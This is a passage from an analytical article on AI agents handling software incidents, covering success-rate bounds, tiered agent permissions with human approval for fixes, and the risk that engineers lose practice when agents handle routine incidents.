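An agent that solves 17 faults out of 17 could still have a true success rate as low as about 84% (the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). If a company's incidents resembled those faults, that rate would be high enough for the rollback and the restart but not for the deletion. The benchmarks provide rough estimates of p, but none reports h, the harm from a wrong action. SRE-Marathon's degradation level combines the effects of good and bad actions. Measuring harm in minutes of outage also leaves out lost data and weakened security, and counting those would raise the required success rate further.

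The calculation supports setting an agent's permissions by action. Tianpan.co proposes four levels of access, starting with a read-only "narrator" that posts a summary for the on-call engineer. Every claim in the summary must link to evidence the engineer can check within 30 seconds, which partly addresses Long's complaint about walls of text. Anthropic's build team already divides the work similarly. Its agent can adjust traffic to new code, but a person must approve a code fix.

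### Losing practice

Kalache (2026), in *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems*, worries that engineers will get too little practice when agents handle the routine incidents. The argument comes from a 1983 paper in which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation takes over the ordinary work and leaves people with the abnormal cases, which they are then less practiced at handling. Kalache predicts that average repair times will fall but complex incidents will take longer to fix.

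An average can hide such a change. Suppose a company has 95 routine incidents a year that take 60 minutes each and 5 complex ones that take 240 minutes each. With an agent, the routine ones drop to 15 minutes and the complex ones rise to 480.

| | Routine | Complex | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60 minutes | 240 minutes | 69 minutes |
| After | 15 minutes | 480 minutes | 38 minutes |

Average repair time falls by almost half even though the worst incidents last twice as long. A vendor's figure for average repair time therefore isn't enough to judge how well an agent works in production, and companies should report complex incidents separately.

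Palcuie has the same worry, and adds that engineers who get woken by a fault have a strong reason to remove its cause, which they lose if an agent handles the fault every time without waking them. Junior engineers also miss the easier incidents they would have learned from. In one case, a colleague with two or three months on the team used Claude to find the cause of a crash before Palcuie had finished reading two pages of logs. The colleague was clearly more effective with Claude, but may have learned less than by reading the logs.

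Read-only access doesn't avoid this problem, because the agent still does most of the investigating. Kalache recommends regular simulations, much as airline captains must complete training or a check every six months. Kalache's employer, Rootly, sells incident-response software and helped create such a simulator. It therefore has an interest in the recommendation, but the reasoning doesn't depend on this interest.

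No agent suspected the failing disk in SREGym, which shows why engineers still need to be able to handle incidents themselves. Newer agents may do better, but any incident they can't resolve will go to a person, and no benchmark measures how well that person would cope. Companies could find out by giving engineers the same kind of unfamiliar incident every few months to resolve without an agent, then comparing teams that rely heavily on agents with teams that don't.
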